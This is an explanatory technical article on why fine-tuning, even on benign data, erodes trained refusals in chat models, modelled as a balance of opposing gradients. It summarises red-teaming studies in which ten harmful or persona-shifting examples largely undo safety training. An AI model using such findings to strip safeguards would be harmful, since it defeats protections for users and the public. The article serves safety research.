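# Whether trained safety behaviour is a balance of opposing gradients, and what that means for fine-tuning

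## How safety behaviour is trained, and how fine-tuning weakens it

Companies that build chat models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as robbing a bank. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a new use, and it can weaken those refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have documented this effect since 2023 but still disagree about its cause, and in particular about what training does to the numbers inside a network.

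### What a training step does

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts.

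The loss measures how wrong such a prediction was. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all", the loss is 0.82; if it was "the", the loss is 1.11. The loss is 4.6 if the model gave the token that came next a probability of one in a hundred, and zero if it gave it a probability of one.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, and the gradient tells it which way to change them. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight the opposite way:

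new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of the same textbook, compares the procedure to a hiker in a canyon who looks for the steepest slope and walks down it. The chapter also works through one step for a toy classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. The example is a positive review with three favourable words and two unfavourable ones. All the weights start at zero, so the classifier gives the right label a probability of one half. The gradient is −1.5 for the weight on favourable words, −1.0 for the weight on unfavourable words and −0.5 for a constant term. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new values are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the probability of the right label rises to about 0.67.

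The step also made the classifier count unfavourable words as a mild sign of a good review, because raising that weight lowered the loss on this review. The change that would lower the loss on one example, taken alone, is its per-example gradient. Only other reviews, with gradients that point the other way, can correct the mistake. Large models are usually trained by averaging the gradients of a batch of examples before each step, but every example still contributes to that average.

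### Where refusal comes from

Developers train a chat model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most data. Meta, for example, pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. For example, when users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity.

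Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, corrects this with tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before, except that it is computed only on the response tokens. Refusals are trained in the same way as other responses. Along with translation and trivia questions, the data includes requests such as how to obtain someone's social security number, each paired with an answer that declines and says why. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe work by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding only 500 safety examples to a large instruction set substantially reduced the harmfulness of the trained models.

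Preference training then adds explicit pressure against worse responses, which supervised fine-tuning lacks. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. For a harmful request, the chosen response typically declines and the rejected one complies, so training pushes the model away from complying. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and similar subjects. The result is an aligned model, which is helpful with most requests and trained to refuse harmful ones.

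All of this training updates the same set of weights. Most examples reward the model for answering the user's request, and a small share reward it for declining.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A customer who adapts an aligned model repeats the same training step on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the existing weights and trains only a small addition to them, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, A and B. At rank 16, the short side of each thin matrix is 16 long, so A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, under one per cent of the original.

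LoRA freezes a model's original weights, but this does not guarantee that the model keeps its old behaviour, because its output depends on the sum of the original matrix and the trained addition. In the widest comparison so far, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on benign data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of their harmful requests before fine-tuning. After LoRA training on general instruction data it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and random seed, and after full fine-tuning on the same datasets with 54% to 84%. Qwen3-8B complied less often, but its compliance also rose more after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. The two methods used different learning rates, so the gap between them cannot be attributed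 simply to the number of trainable weights.

### How researchers measure refusal

Evaluators send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count what comes back. The attack success rate is the share of those requests to which the model gives an unsafe answer:

attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ harmful requests sent

The word "attack" is a leftover from security research. A plainly worded request with no trick in it counts too.

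Most studies use a second language model, called the judge, to decide which answers are unsafe, because reading them by hand is slow and draining. The judge receives the request, the answer and a written rubric, and returns a label or a score. Cao and colleagues had their judges sort answers into four groups: refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. Two judges from different model families agreed on whether the model had complied for 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers. This makes it unlikely that the effect is a quirk of one judge, though both could make the same mistakes.

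The measured rate of harmful answers can depend heavily on the scoring method. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, scored the same answers from one badly damaged model in several ways. Their GPT-4 judge put 91.8% of the answers in its worst category, while OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks mainly for toxic or explicit language, flagged 10.3%. A search for stock refusal phrases came close to the judge's result on that model but did worse on others, because it checks only wording. Asked for a scientific-sounding article that links vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article concluding that no such link exists. The phrase search counted this as harmful because it contained no apology. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and the reliable comparison is between a model before and after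 fine-tuning, using the same judge and the same list of requests.

### The 2023 study

The paper by Qi and colleagues made it widely known that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through the company's fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download. Both models are now several generations out of date. The team wrote 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, using the relevant policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, which makes it a strict form of attack success rate.

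They tried three kinds of fine-tuning data. The first was openly harmful. The second, which they called identity-shifting, had no harmful content but gave the model a new, wholly obedient persona. The third was benign: Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate |
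|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Harmful | 100 examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting (highest rate found) | 10 examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Benign: Alpaca | one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Benign: Dolly | one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Benign: LLaVA-Instruct | one pass | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.)

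The top rows drew the attention because ten examples had undone an expensive programme of safety training. But any theory would predict some loss there, since training a model to comply with harmful requests directly contradicts its refusals. The benign rows are harder to explain, because nothing in Alpaca teaches a model to help with fraud.

In the same paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell with longer training on Alpaca, from 31.8% after one pass over the data to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspected that the overtrained model had become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. In both models and across the benign datasets, safety weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. The team could not tell whether this was due to thin coverage in the original safety data or something in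 the pretraining text.

The researchers also tried adding refusals back by mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after training was 21.8%, down from 31.8% without them. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. The missing refusals therefore matter, but adding more than 250 made little further difference. The researchers' explanation was that the model had first learned safety through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, and that imitating a few hundred refusals may not give the same result.

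Fine-tuning also weakens safety behaviour in newer models. In September 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%.

How much refusal weakens depends heavily on which benign data a customer uses. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points, and 84 of their 138 fine-tuned models met that threshold. Among the LoRA runs on seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the bank-robbery request after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples but still refused it after 1,600 mathematics problems.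 OLMo-2-13B was an exception, as the mathematics problems raised its compliance by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied by chance, with runs that differed only in their random seed a median of 5 points apart and in one case 26.

### Settled, or held in place?

None of this shows what state the original training had left the models in. Refusal may have been settled, with each training example no longer producing any change in the weights, so that they would have stayed where they were with or without the refusals in the data. Or the refusals may still have been pushing the weights one way while the far more numerous helpful examples pushed them the other way. In that case the refusal examples had been holding the behaviour in place, and a customer who trains on Alpaca alone brings back the push towards helpfulness without the refusals that had balanced it. The refusal rate falls in both cases.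 Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not decide between them.

The balance view, one of four competing explanations, holds that safety training ends with opposing gradients that cancel, and that new data upsets this balance. It predicts that the damage to safety depends on the direction of the new gradients. As Guo and colleagues, who dispute this prediction, put it, benign data without conflicting examples should leave safety intact.

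The elasticity view is that an aligned model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour because pretraining used far more data than alignment did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits the idea to Ji and colleagues. If they are right, fine-tuning should quickly move the model back toward the base model, whatever the new data are about.

According to the curvature view, the loss on refusals curves so sharply along a few directions in weight space that a small, unrelated update can ruin the model's refusals. Fine-tuning on a few random benign examples would then be enough to cause damage, though conflicting examples might increase it, and the damage should be concentrated where the curvature is high.

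The remaining view is that refusal, like any other skill, fades when training moves on to something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cao and colleagues reason that a model that has forgotten in this sense would stop refusing because it could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This can be checked inside the network, because the model's internal states should no longer separate the two kinds of request.

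## How opposing gradients cancel, and what new data does to the balance

Training lowers a weighted average of the losses on individual examples. Let w₁, w₂ and so on stand for each example's share of the data, and g₁, g₂ and so on for the per-example gradients. At a minimum of the average loss,

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ = 0

This condition concerns only the sum of the gradients, so there are two ways to meet it. Every gradient can be zero, in which case no example would change the weights. Or the gradients can be nonzero but cancel, in which case the weights are at a balanced minimum. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the model's behaviour while the data stay the same. But if a developer deletes half the examples and continues training, weights at a balanced minimum start to move unless the remaining gradients still cancel.

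In optimisation theory, interpolation means that a single setting of the weights minimises the loss on every example. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) measures how far a problem is from interpolation by its gradient noise, the variance of the per-example gradients at the minimum. Interpolation implies zero gradient noise, and the reverse holds if the loss on each example is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Neural network losses are not convex, so a zero gradient may also mark a local minimum or a saddle point.

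A model with more weights than training examples can often fit all of them, but no model, however large, can do so when the same input appears with different targets, as often happens in ordinary text. The textbook model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". Suppose "all" follows that phrase 44% of the time. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for each token, which is the predicted probability minus the target. When the next token is "all", the gradient on its score is 0.44 − 1 = −0.56. Otherwise, it is +0.44. The first happens 44% of the time and the second 56%, so the gradients cancel exactly on average, although none of them is zero.

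A well-pretrained language model is therefore close to a balanced minimum whatever its developers do about safety. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) reports a similar balance in image classifiers, where gradients from pictures of planes against a blue sky oppose those from other pictures with the same sky. The dispute is over whether refusal in particular depends on such a balance.

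### One refusal score

A model with a single adjustable number is enough to show most of what follows. Call the number z. It is the refusal margin, the score for refusing minus the score for complying, and the model refuses with probability

s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A share p of the training examples have a refusal as the target and the rest have compliance. The model cannot tell the two kinds apart, so one value of z has to serve for both. The loss is −ln s(z) on a refusal example and −ln(1 − s(z)) on a compliance example, which makes the gradients s(z) − 1 and s(z). Weighting them by their shares gives

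p(s(z) − 1) + (1 − p)s(z) = s(z) − p

The sum is zero when the model refuses with probability p, that is, at z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.6, the margin settles at 0.41. Each refusal example then has a gradient of −0.4 and each compliance example has one of 0.6. Multiplied by their shares, these become −0.24 and 0.24, so they cancel. If the model always gives the likelier answer, it refuses every time, and a user might see no sign of the opposing gradients. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, it complies four times in ten.

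With p = 0.99, the margin is 4.60 and each side pulls with a strength of only 0.0099. The pull is weak because compliance examples are rare. Each compliance example still has a gradient of 0.99, which is close to the maximum and 99 times that of a refusal example.

This conflict depends on the assumption that the model cannot tell the examples apart. If it could, it would learn a high margin for one kind of request and a low margin for the other. Real models are somewhere in between. They easily distinguish a request for help robbing a bank from a request for a poem, but the same weights handle both, and some harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, look a little like harmful ones.

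Even without conflict, the gradients would approach zero but never reach it. The gradient on a refusal example has size 1 − s(z), which is positive for every finite z, so "settled" is a matter of degree.

The weights also need not be at rest at a balanced minimum. Each step uses only a batch of examples, and a batch with too many or too few refusals moves z off its balance point. In this example the gradient noise is p(1 − p), which equals the pull on each side. The *Handbook* shows that, for convex losses, a constant learning rate leaves an error proportional to this noise, however long training lasts. Developers usually shrink the learning rate towards the end of training, so the weights can come to rest while individual examples still have large gradients.

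### Measuring cancellation

The cancellation ratio compares the combined gradient with the gradients that went into it:

cancellation ratio = ‖w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ‖ / (w₁‖g₁‖ + … + wₙ‖gₙ‖)

The double bars mean length. The ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. It is undefined if all the gradients are zero.

The ratio alone does not measure how strong a conflict is. In the refusal example, it is 0 at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.99 because both are exact minima, but the denominator is 0.48 in the first case and 0.0198 in the second. A researcher who wants to know how strongly the gradients oppose each other in a balance needs both the ratio and the denominator.

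A low ratio can also arise without any opposition. If n gradients have equal lengths and shares and are perpendicular to one another, the ratio is 1/√n, so 10,000 such gradients would give 0.01. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) plots this value as a reference level beside its measurements. It also states that low ratios do not establish that the total gradient vanishes or that cancellation keeps a model where it is.

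*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) uses a squared version of the ratio, scaled to count how many examples a training step on one example helps, including itself. Perpendicular gradients give 1 and complete cancellation gives 0. For an image classifier and a sample of 50,000 pictures, the count began near 1, rose to about 40 within a few passes over the data and ended near 1 again. Late in training, the examples were therefore roughly independent of one another on average, rather than balanced between two groups with opposing gradients. However, an average over a whole network could hide a conflict that involves only a few weights. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports this problem in language models, where measurements of whole layers hid extreme cancellation in individual weights.

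The evidence of opposition is stronger for pretraining. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14 million to 472 million weights and computed one minus the ratio separately for each weight, treating every token as an example. Cancellation was high from the beginning and peaked just as improvement in the loss abruptly slowed. Some of the early cancellation is probably due to chance, since even random signs mostly cancel in a sum over thousands of tokens.

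Their measurements of the loss itself are harder to attribute to chance. The overall improvement equals the average size of the change per token, multiplied by one minus the cancellation. During the slowdown, cancellation rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so worse predictions on some tokens came to offset most of the improvement on others. This reduced the overall improvement by a factor of ten, while the fall in the average size of the changes, from 0.75 to 0.5, reduced it by a factor of only 1.5.

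Counting the weights on which examples disagree makes the conflict look much larger than measuring how much of the gradient cancels. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients from different prompt templates in two Llama models. The templates pushed 57% of the trainable weights in opposite directions in the smaller model and 64% in the larger, but only about 18% to 20% of the gradient magnitude cancelled. Evidently, for most of the weights in conflict, the gradient on at least one side was small.

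### Changing the mixture

In a mixture shift, the proportions of the data change but every kind of example stays in training. For the model with p = 0.6, adding compliance examples equal to 25% of the original data lowers the refusal share to 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 and the margin at the new minimum to −0.08. The probability of refusing drops by only 12 percentage points, but a model that always gives the more likely answer switches from always refusing to always complying.

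Adding 20% more data would have brought this model to a tie. Starting from p = 0.99, a tie takes 98% more data, because there have to be as many compliance examples as refusals.

The new data lowers the more reliable model's margin by more. Adding 25% takes it from 4.60 to 1.34, while the less reliable model's margin falls from 0.41 to −0.08. The more reliable model still refuses because its margin started much further above zero.

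### Withdrawing the refusals

Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone is not a mixture shift but data withdrawal, because the refusals are absent. In the one-number model, withdrawal means training on compliance examples alone. Their gradient is s(z), which is never zero, so there is no new balance point and z falls for as long as training continues:

dz/dt = −s(z)

Time t here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Since 1/s(z) = 1 + e⁻ᶻ, integrating from a starting margin z₀ down to zero gives the time until the likelier answer changes:

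time to z = 0 is z₀ + 1 − e^(−z₀)

The table compares this time with the strength of the original conflict and with the size of mixture shift needed for a tie.

| Share of refusals, p | Margin at the minimum | Pull on each side | Added compliance data for a tie | Time to a tie on compliance data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 20% | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 98% | 5.59 |
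| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 99.98% | 10.21 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the model with p = 0.6 reaches the tie in 7 or 8 steps and the model with p = 0.99 in about 56. The second model takes less than eight times as long, although the opposing pull in it was 24 times weaker. Reducing failures from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand less than doubles the time. This is because the margin falls at a speed between 0.5 and 1 until the tie, however reliable the refusals were at first. A more reliable model starts with a larger margin, but the margin grows only with the logarithm of the odds.

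Withdrawal therefore eventually removes even a behaviour with almost no opposing gradient. If a model stops refusing after enough fine-tuning, that alone is not evidence that its refusals depended on a balance. All four views predict some loss, so how long it takes is more informative than whether it happens.

The example also makes withdrawal look more destructive than it need be, because its compliance examples are indistinguishable from harmful requests. Most of Alpaca is easy to distinguish from them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives the more general rule for one small step:

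change in scores = learning rate × kernel × (target − prediction)

The kernel is a matrix built from the gradients of the scores. It measures how far a weight change made for one prompt moves the scores on another. If the kernel is small for a recipe request and a bank-robbery request, training on the recipe request lowers the margin on the robbery request slowly.

The last factor in the rule is a problem for the simplest form of the balance view. An aligned model already complies with recipe requests, so its prediction about whether to comply or refuse nearly matches the target, and the gradient from that choice is close to zero. The fine-tuning examples still have sizeable gradients, but these come from the wording, style and length of the answers. If training on recipes weakens refusal, it must do so largely through those features or through weights used for both recipes and refusal.

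### How far a small change moves the minimum

The refusal example has an exact solution. For a larger model there is an approximation that works for small changes in the data. Suppose a developer adds new data with a small weight ε. At the old minimum the original gradients sum to zero, so the only unbalanced force is ε times the new data's gradient, g_new. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the original total gradient by HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records the curvature of the loss. The weights come to rest where the two forces cancel, at HΔ + εg_new = 0, so

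Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_new

The minimum moves against the new data's gradient, farther in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this formula from statistics into machine learning to estimate the effect of single training examples. They describe the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, as measuring the "resistance" of the other examples to the removal of one. They tested the formula by deleting examples from the training data of a simple handwritten-digit classifier and retraining it, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the real ones.

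In the refusal example the curvature is p(1 − p), again equal to the pull on each side, so stronger opposing pulls make the balance stiffer. Compliance data have a gradient of p at the old minimum, so the margin moves by −1/(1 − p) for each unit of ε, which is −2.5 at p = 0.6 and −100 at p = 0.99. Adding 1% of compliance data should lower the two margins by 0.025 and 1.0. The exact figures are 0.025 and 0.69. The formula overestimates the change for the more reliable model because the curvature increases as the margin falls.

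That same 1% of data lowers the probability of refusing by about 1 percentage point in the reliable model and about 0.6 in the other. The reliable model therefore appears less than twice as sensitive when researchers measure the probability, but forty times as sensitive when they measure the score.

The formula is less dependable in large networks. It assumes a single minimum and a Hessian that has an inverse, and neural networks often have neither. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why its predictions match retraining so poorly in networks, and divided the discrepancy into five parts. The three largest had little to do with the arithmetic:

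- Retraining usually starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes a change from the current ones.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a term that also keeps the solution near the current weights.
- Networks seldom reach a minimum before training stops, so retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer.

In most of the networks, the errors from the approximation itself were at least ten times smaller. This is fairly encouraging for applying the formula to fine-tuning, which also starts from the current weights and takes a limited number of steps. The formula also requires the change in the data to be small, which is harder to satisfy, since removing every refusal at once is a large change.

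### When a gradual shift has a sudden effect

A smooth, strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum and nonzero curvature in every direction. Bae and colleagues note that, by the implicit function theorem, the minimum therefore changes smoothly with the weight on an example. A slight change in the data can move it only slightly. A jump in behaviour must have another cause, and there are at least three candidates.

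The simplest explanation for an abrupt change in behaviour is a threshold on the output. When the mixture shifted from 0.6 to 0.48, the margin fell smoothly from 0.41 to −0.08, and the answer reversed only because the rule was to always give the likelier one. Withdrawal produces a similar effect. Starting from p = 0.99, the probability of refusing stays above 90% for nearly half the time it takes to reach a tie. Someone who checked only the answers would see almost no change during that period and then a rapid collapse, even though the margin was falling throughout.

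The minimum can also appear to jump along a nearly flat direction, for a different reason. The response formula divides by the curvature, so when the curvature is close to zero, a very small change in the data moves the minimum a long way. The movement is still continuous, but anyone who tests only a few mixtures may mistake it for a jump.

A loss with two separate minima can produce a real jump. The loss z⁴/4 − z²/2 has one minimum at z = 1, where the model refuses, and another at z = −1, where it complies. New data add a term hz, which pushes steadily towards compliance. As h grows, the refusing minimum shifts gradually from 1 to 0.58. When h passes 0.385, that minimum disappears and z falls to about −1.15. Removing the new data does not undo the change, because z then settles at the complying minimum, −1. A threshold effect, by contrast, reverses once the old mixture returns and training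 has had time to act on it.

The curvature at the refusing minimum falls from 2 to zero as the jump approaches, so the same small change in the data moves z further and further. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this kind of responsiveness susceptibility. In principle, a researcher could measure it while the model was still refusing.

### Equal outputs, unequal sensitivity

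Two models can give identical outputs and still respond very differently to the same training step. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. Only the product matters for the output, so a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function. Let G be the rate at which the loss rises with the product ab. The gradient is then Gb for the weight a and Ga for the weight b, and a small step changes the product by about

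−learning rate × G × (a² + b²)

The last factor is 2 for the even pair and about 100 for the uneven one. With G = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the even pair to 0.99 each, which lowers their product only from 1 to 0.98. The same step changes the uneven pair to 9.999 and 0, so their product falls to 0 and the model loses its function completely.

Full networks behave similarly. In *Path-SGD* (2015), a network for handwritten digits trained far worse from unbalanced starting weights than from balanced ones. The paper also illustrates how two networks that compute the same function can compute very different functions after a single update. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a general rule for simple networks that rescaling a unit by a factor ρ multiplies the speed of learning on one side of it by ρ² and on the other by 1/ρ². This rule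 assumes a network without normalisation layers. Language models have these layers, so the factor of 50 in the two-weight example is not an estimate for a chat model.

The usual optimisers for language models also reduce the gap. Adam, the best known, divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so weights tend to move by similar amounts. If a and b move by the same amount, the product changes in proportion to a + b, which is 2 for the even pair and 10.1 for the uneven one, so a fivefold difference remains.

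If new data shift the best value of ab from 1 to 0.9, the uneven pair reaches 0.9 after enough training, just as the other model does, but at a different speed. The speed matters because fine-tuning is usually short. Two chat models with the same refusal rate and the same conflict in their training data could therefore lose their refusals at very different speeds when fine-tuned on the same 1,600 Alpaca examples. A researcher who saw only the speeds might wrongly conclude that the faster one had more conflict in its training data.

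## The view that safety is held between conflicting training signals

The clearest evidence that a network can settle between opposing groups of examples comes from image classifiers. Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and trucks. They computed every step from the whole training set (full-batch gradient descent), so random batch selection could not affect the result. After each step they measured how the loss on each picture had changed, and picked out the pictures with the largest increases and decreases.

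These pictures fell into pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. Wheels and headlights, for example, can belong to either a car or a truck. A training step that lowered the loss on one group usually raised it on the other. Rosenfeld and Risteski call such pairs opposing signals. They grouped the pictures by eye, which leaves room for judgement, but the pictures also had much larger gradients and much higher curvature than randomly chosen ones.

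### "Sky means plane"

Their main example is a bright blue background. Early in training, the network cannot tell a bird from a plane, but it can detect blue. Most pictures with a blue sky show planes, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to make "plane" more probable whenever there is sky. This lowers the loss on planes but raises it on everything else photographed against the sky. The weights soon reach a point where the gradients from these two groups cancel. Rosenfeld and Risteski picture this point as the floor of a narrow valley, where a small move to either side sharply raises the loss on one of the groups.

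Training then continues along the valley floor and strengthens the network's response to useful features, including blue. The same small change in the weights now has a larger effect on the output, so the valley gets narrower. Once the training steps are too long for the valley, the weights jump from one wall to the other. One step makes "plane" more probable for every picture with sky, the next makes it less probable, and the swings grow. The overall loss barely changes at first because few pictures are affected, but eventually it spikes. After that, either the network relies less on the sky, which widens the valley again, or the weights land in a different region.

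To check this account, the researchers showed the network a plain block of sky blue during training. Its predictions swung towards "plane" and away again, as expected. Its response to the colour rose quickly, then slowly shrank as it learned to use other features. In a second network, trained with steps too small to overshoot, the response kept growing. Overshooting, rather than a steady balance, therefore weakened the network's reliance on a misleading feature.

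This picture appeals to people who study safety training because it describes a model whose overall loss looks healthy, in which a minority of the data maintains some behaviour and a small change in another direction does a lot of damage.

### Opposition in language models

Rosenfeld and Risteski also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on web text and found opposing groups in the text. In one pair, the token after a colon is often "the" if the sentence continues and often a new line if a list follows. Another pair came from whether writers put a full stop before or after a closing quotation mark. The losses on these groups oscillated during training, as they had for the pictures.

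This shows that next-token prediction produces opposing signals, but not that a finished language model is still balanced between them. A model can resolve the conflict over colons by using the rest of the sentence. All the networks in the study were trained from scratch, and no experiment involved safety data or fine-tuning. The optimiser also matters. In a ResNet-18 trained with Adam, the usual choice for language models, the response to the shared features fell quickly and the oscillation soon ended.

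Mircea and colleagues, who measured cancellation in pretraining, call the pattern zero-sum learning because gains on some tokens come at the expense of others. It began when the loss started to fall more slowly, after roughly 5,000 training steps. Two larger models trained by another group, with one billion and seven billion weights, showed the same slowdown.

They found evidence against overshooting, in which a step too long for a narrow valley in the loss would also help some tokens and hurt others. The loss became flatter along the direction of the training steps as the slowdown set in. After the slowdown, each token's gradient also predicted the change in its loss almost perfectly, which would not happen if steps were jumping across a valley. So gradients can oppose each other strongly without the steep walls that made the balance in the image classifier delicate.

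Larger models improved faster after the slowdown. Doubling the number of training steps then lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest. The larger models had more weights on which the gradients from different tokens pointed the same way, even though gradients cancelled more on the average weight. If the same holds for safety training, larger chat models should have more room to learn refusal without a conflict, but Mircea and colleagues studied only pretraining.

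In one well-documented case, which did not involve safety, opposing gradients trapped a language model during fine-tuning. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on a two-choice reasoning test. With some random seeds, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. In one such run, the cosine between the gradients from correctly and wrongly answered questions was negative in 90% of steps and below −0.5 in more than 30%. (The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) In a successful run, most values were above −0.25.

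Bui and Wang then upset the balance by scaling down the gradients from correctly answered questions. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 78.7% to 85.8%, and the typical spread between seeds fell from 11.1 points to 1.4. This is how a model at a balanced minimum should respond when one of the opposing gradients is weakened. However, the stuck model's internal representations of different questions had become nearly identical, so it could not tell the questions apart, whereas a chat model can tell harmful requests from everyday ones.

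### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Applying the idea to safety requires evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and training for one at a time shows that they can. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, started with a version of Mistral-7B that gave harmless answers 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone cut this to 39%. Reinforcement learning for safety alone raised it to 99% but lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.3 to −7.2.

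Training for helpfulness and harmlessness at once improved both. The best balanced version gave harmless answers 84% of the time and had a helpfulness score of 7.5. The starting model could therefore still improve on one aim without getting worse on the other. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pareto-critical point, where such joint progress ends. At this point, no small step improves every objective, and some weighted sum of the objectives' gradients is zero. A balanced minimum between helpfulness and harmlessness is a point of this kind. How close a commercial model comes to one depends on how long its developer trains it and on what data.

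In preference training, two objectives can produce gradients that point in exactly opposite directions. This happens when annotators compare the same two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and choose different winners. The usual loss depends on the responses only through the difference between their scores, so swapping the winner reverses the gradient's direction. The cosine between the two gradients is −1 whatever the model's size. In the summarisation data that Chen and colleagues used, the aims were quality and brevity, and they conflicted in 60% of 92,858 pairs because the better summary was also longer. A request for bomb-making instructions produces the same reversal, since a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness.

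Developers can remove this particular conflict by deciding in advance that refusal takes priority. A subtler conflict remains, because refusals spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this spread to "refusal triggers", the cues in a prompt that a model learns to associate with refusing. Some of these cues are harmless in themselves, such as the word "kill", which appears both in requests about murder and in questions about frozen computer processes. Harmful training examples containing the word push the model to refuse, and harmless ones push it to answer.

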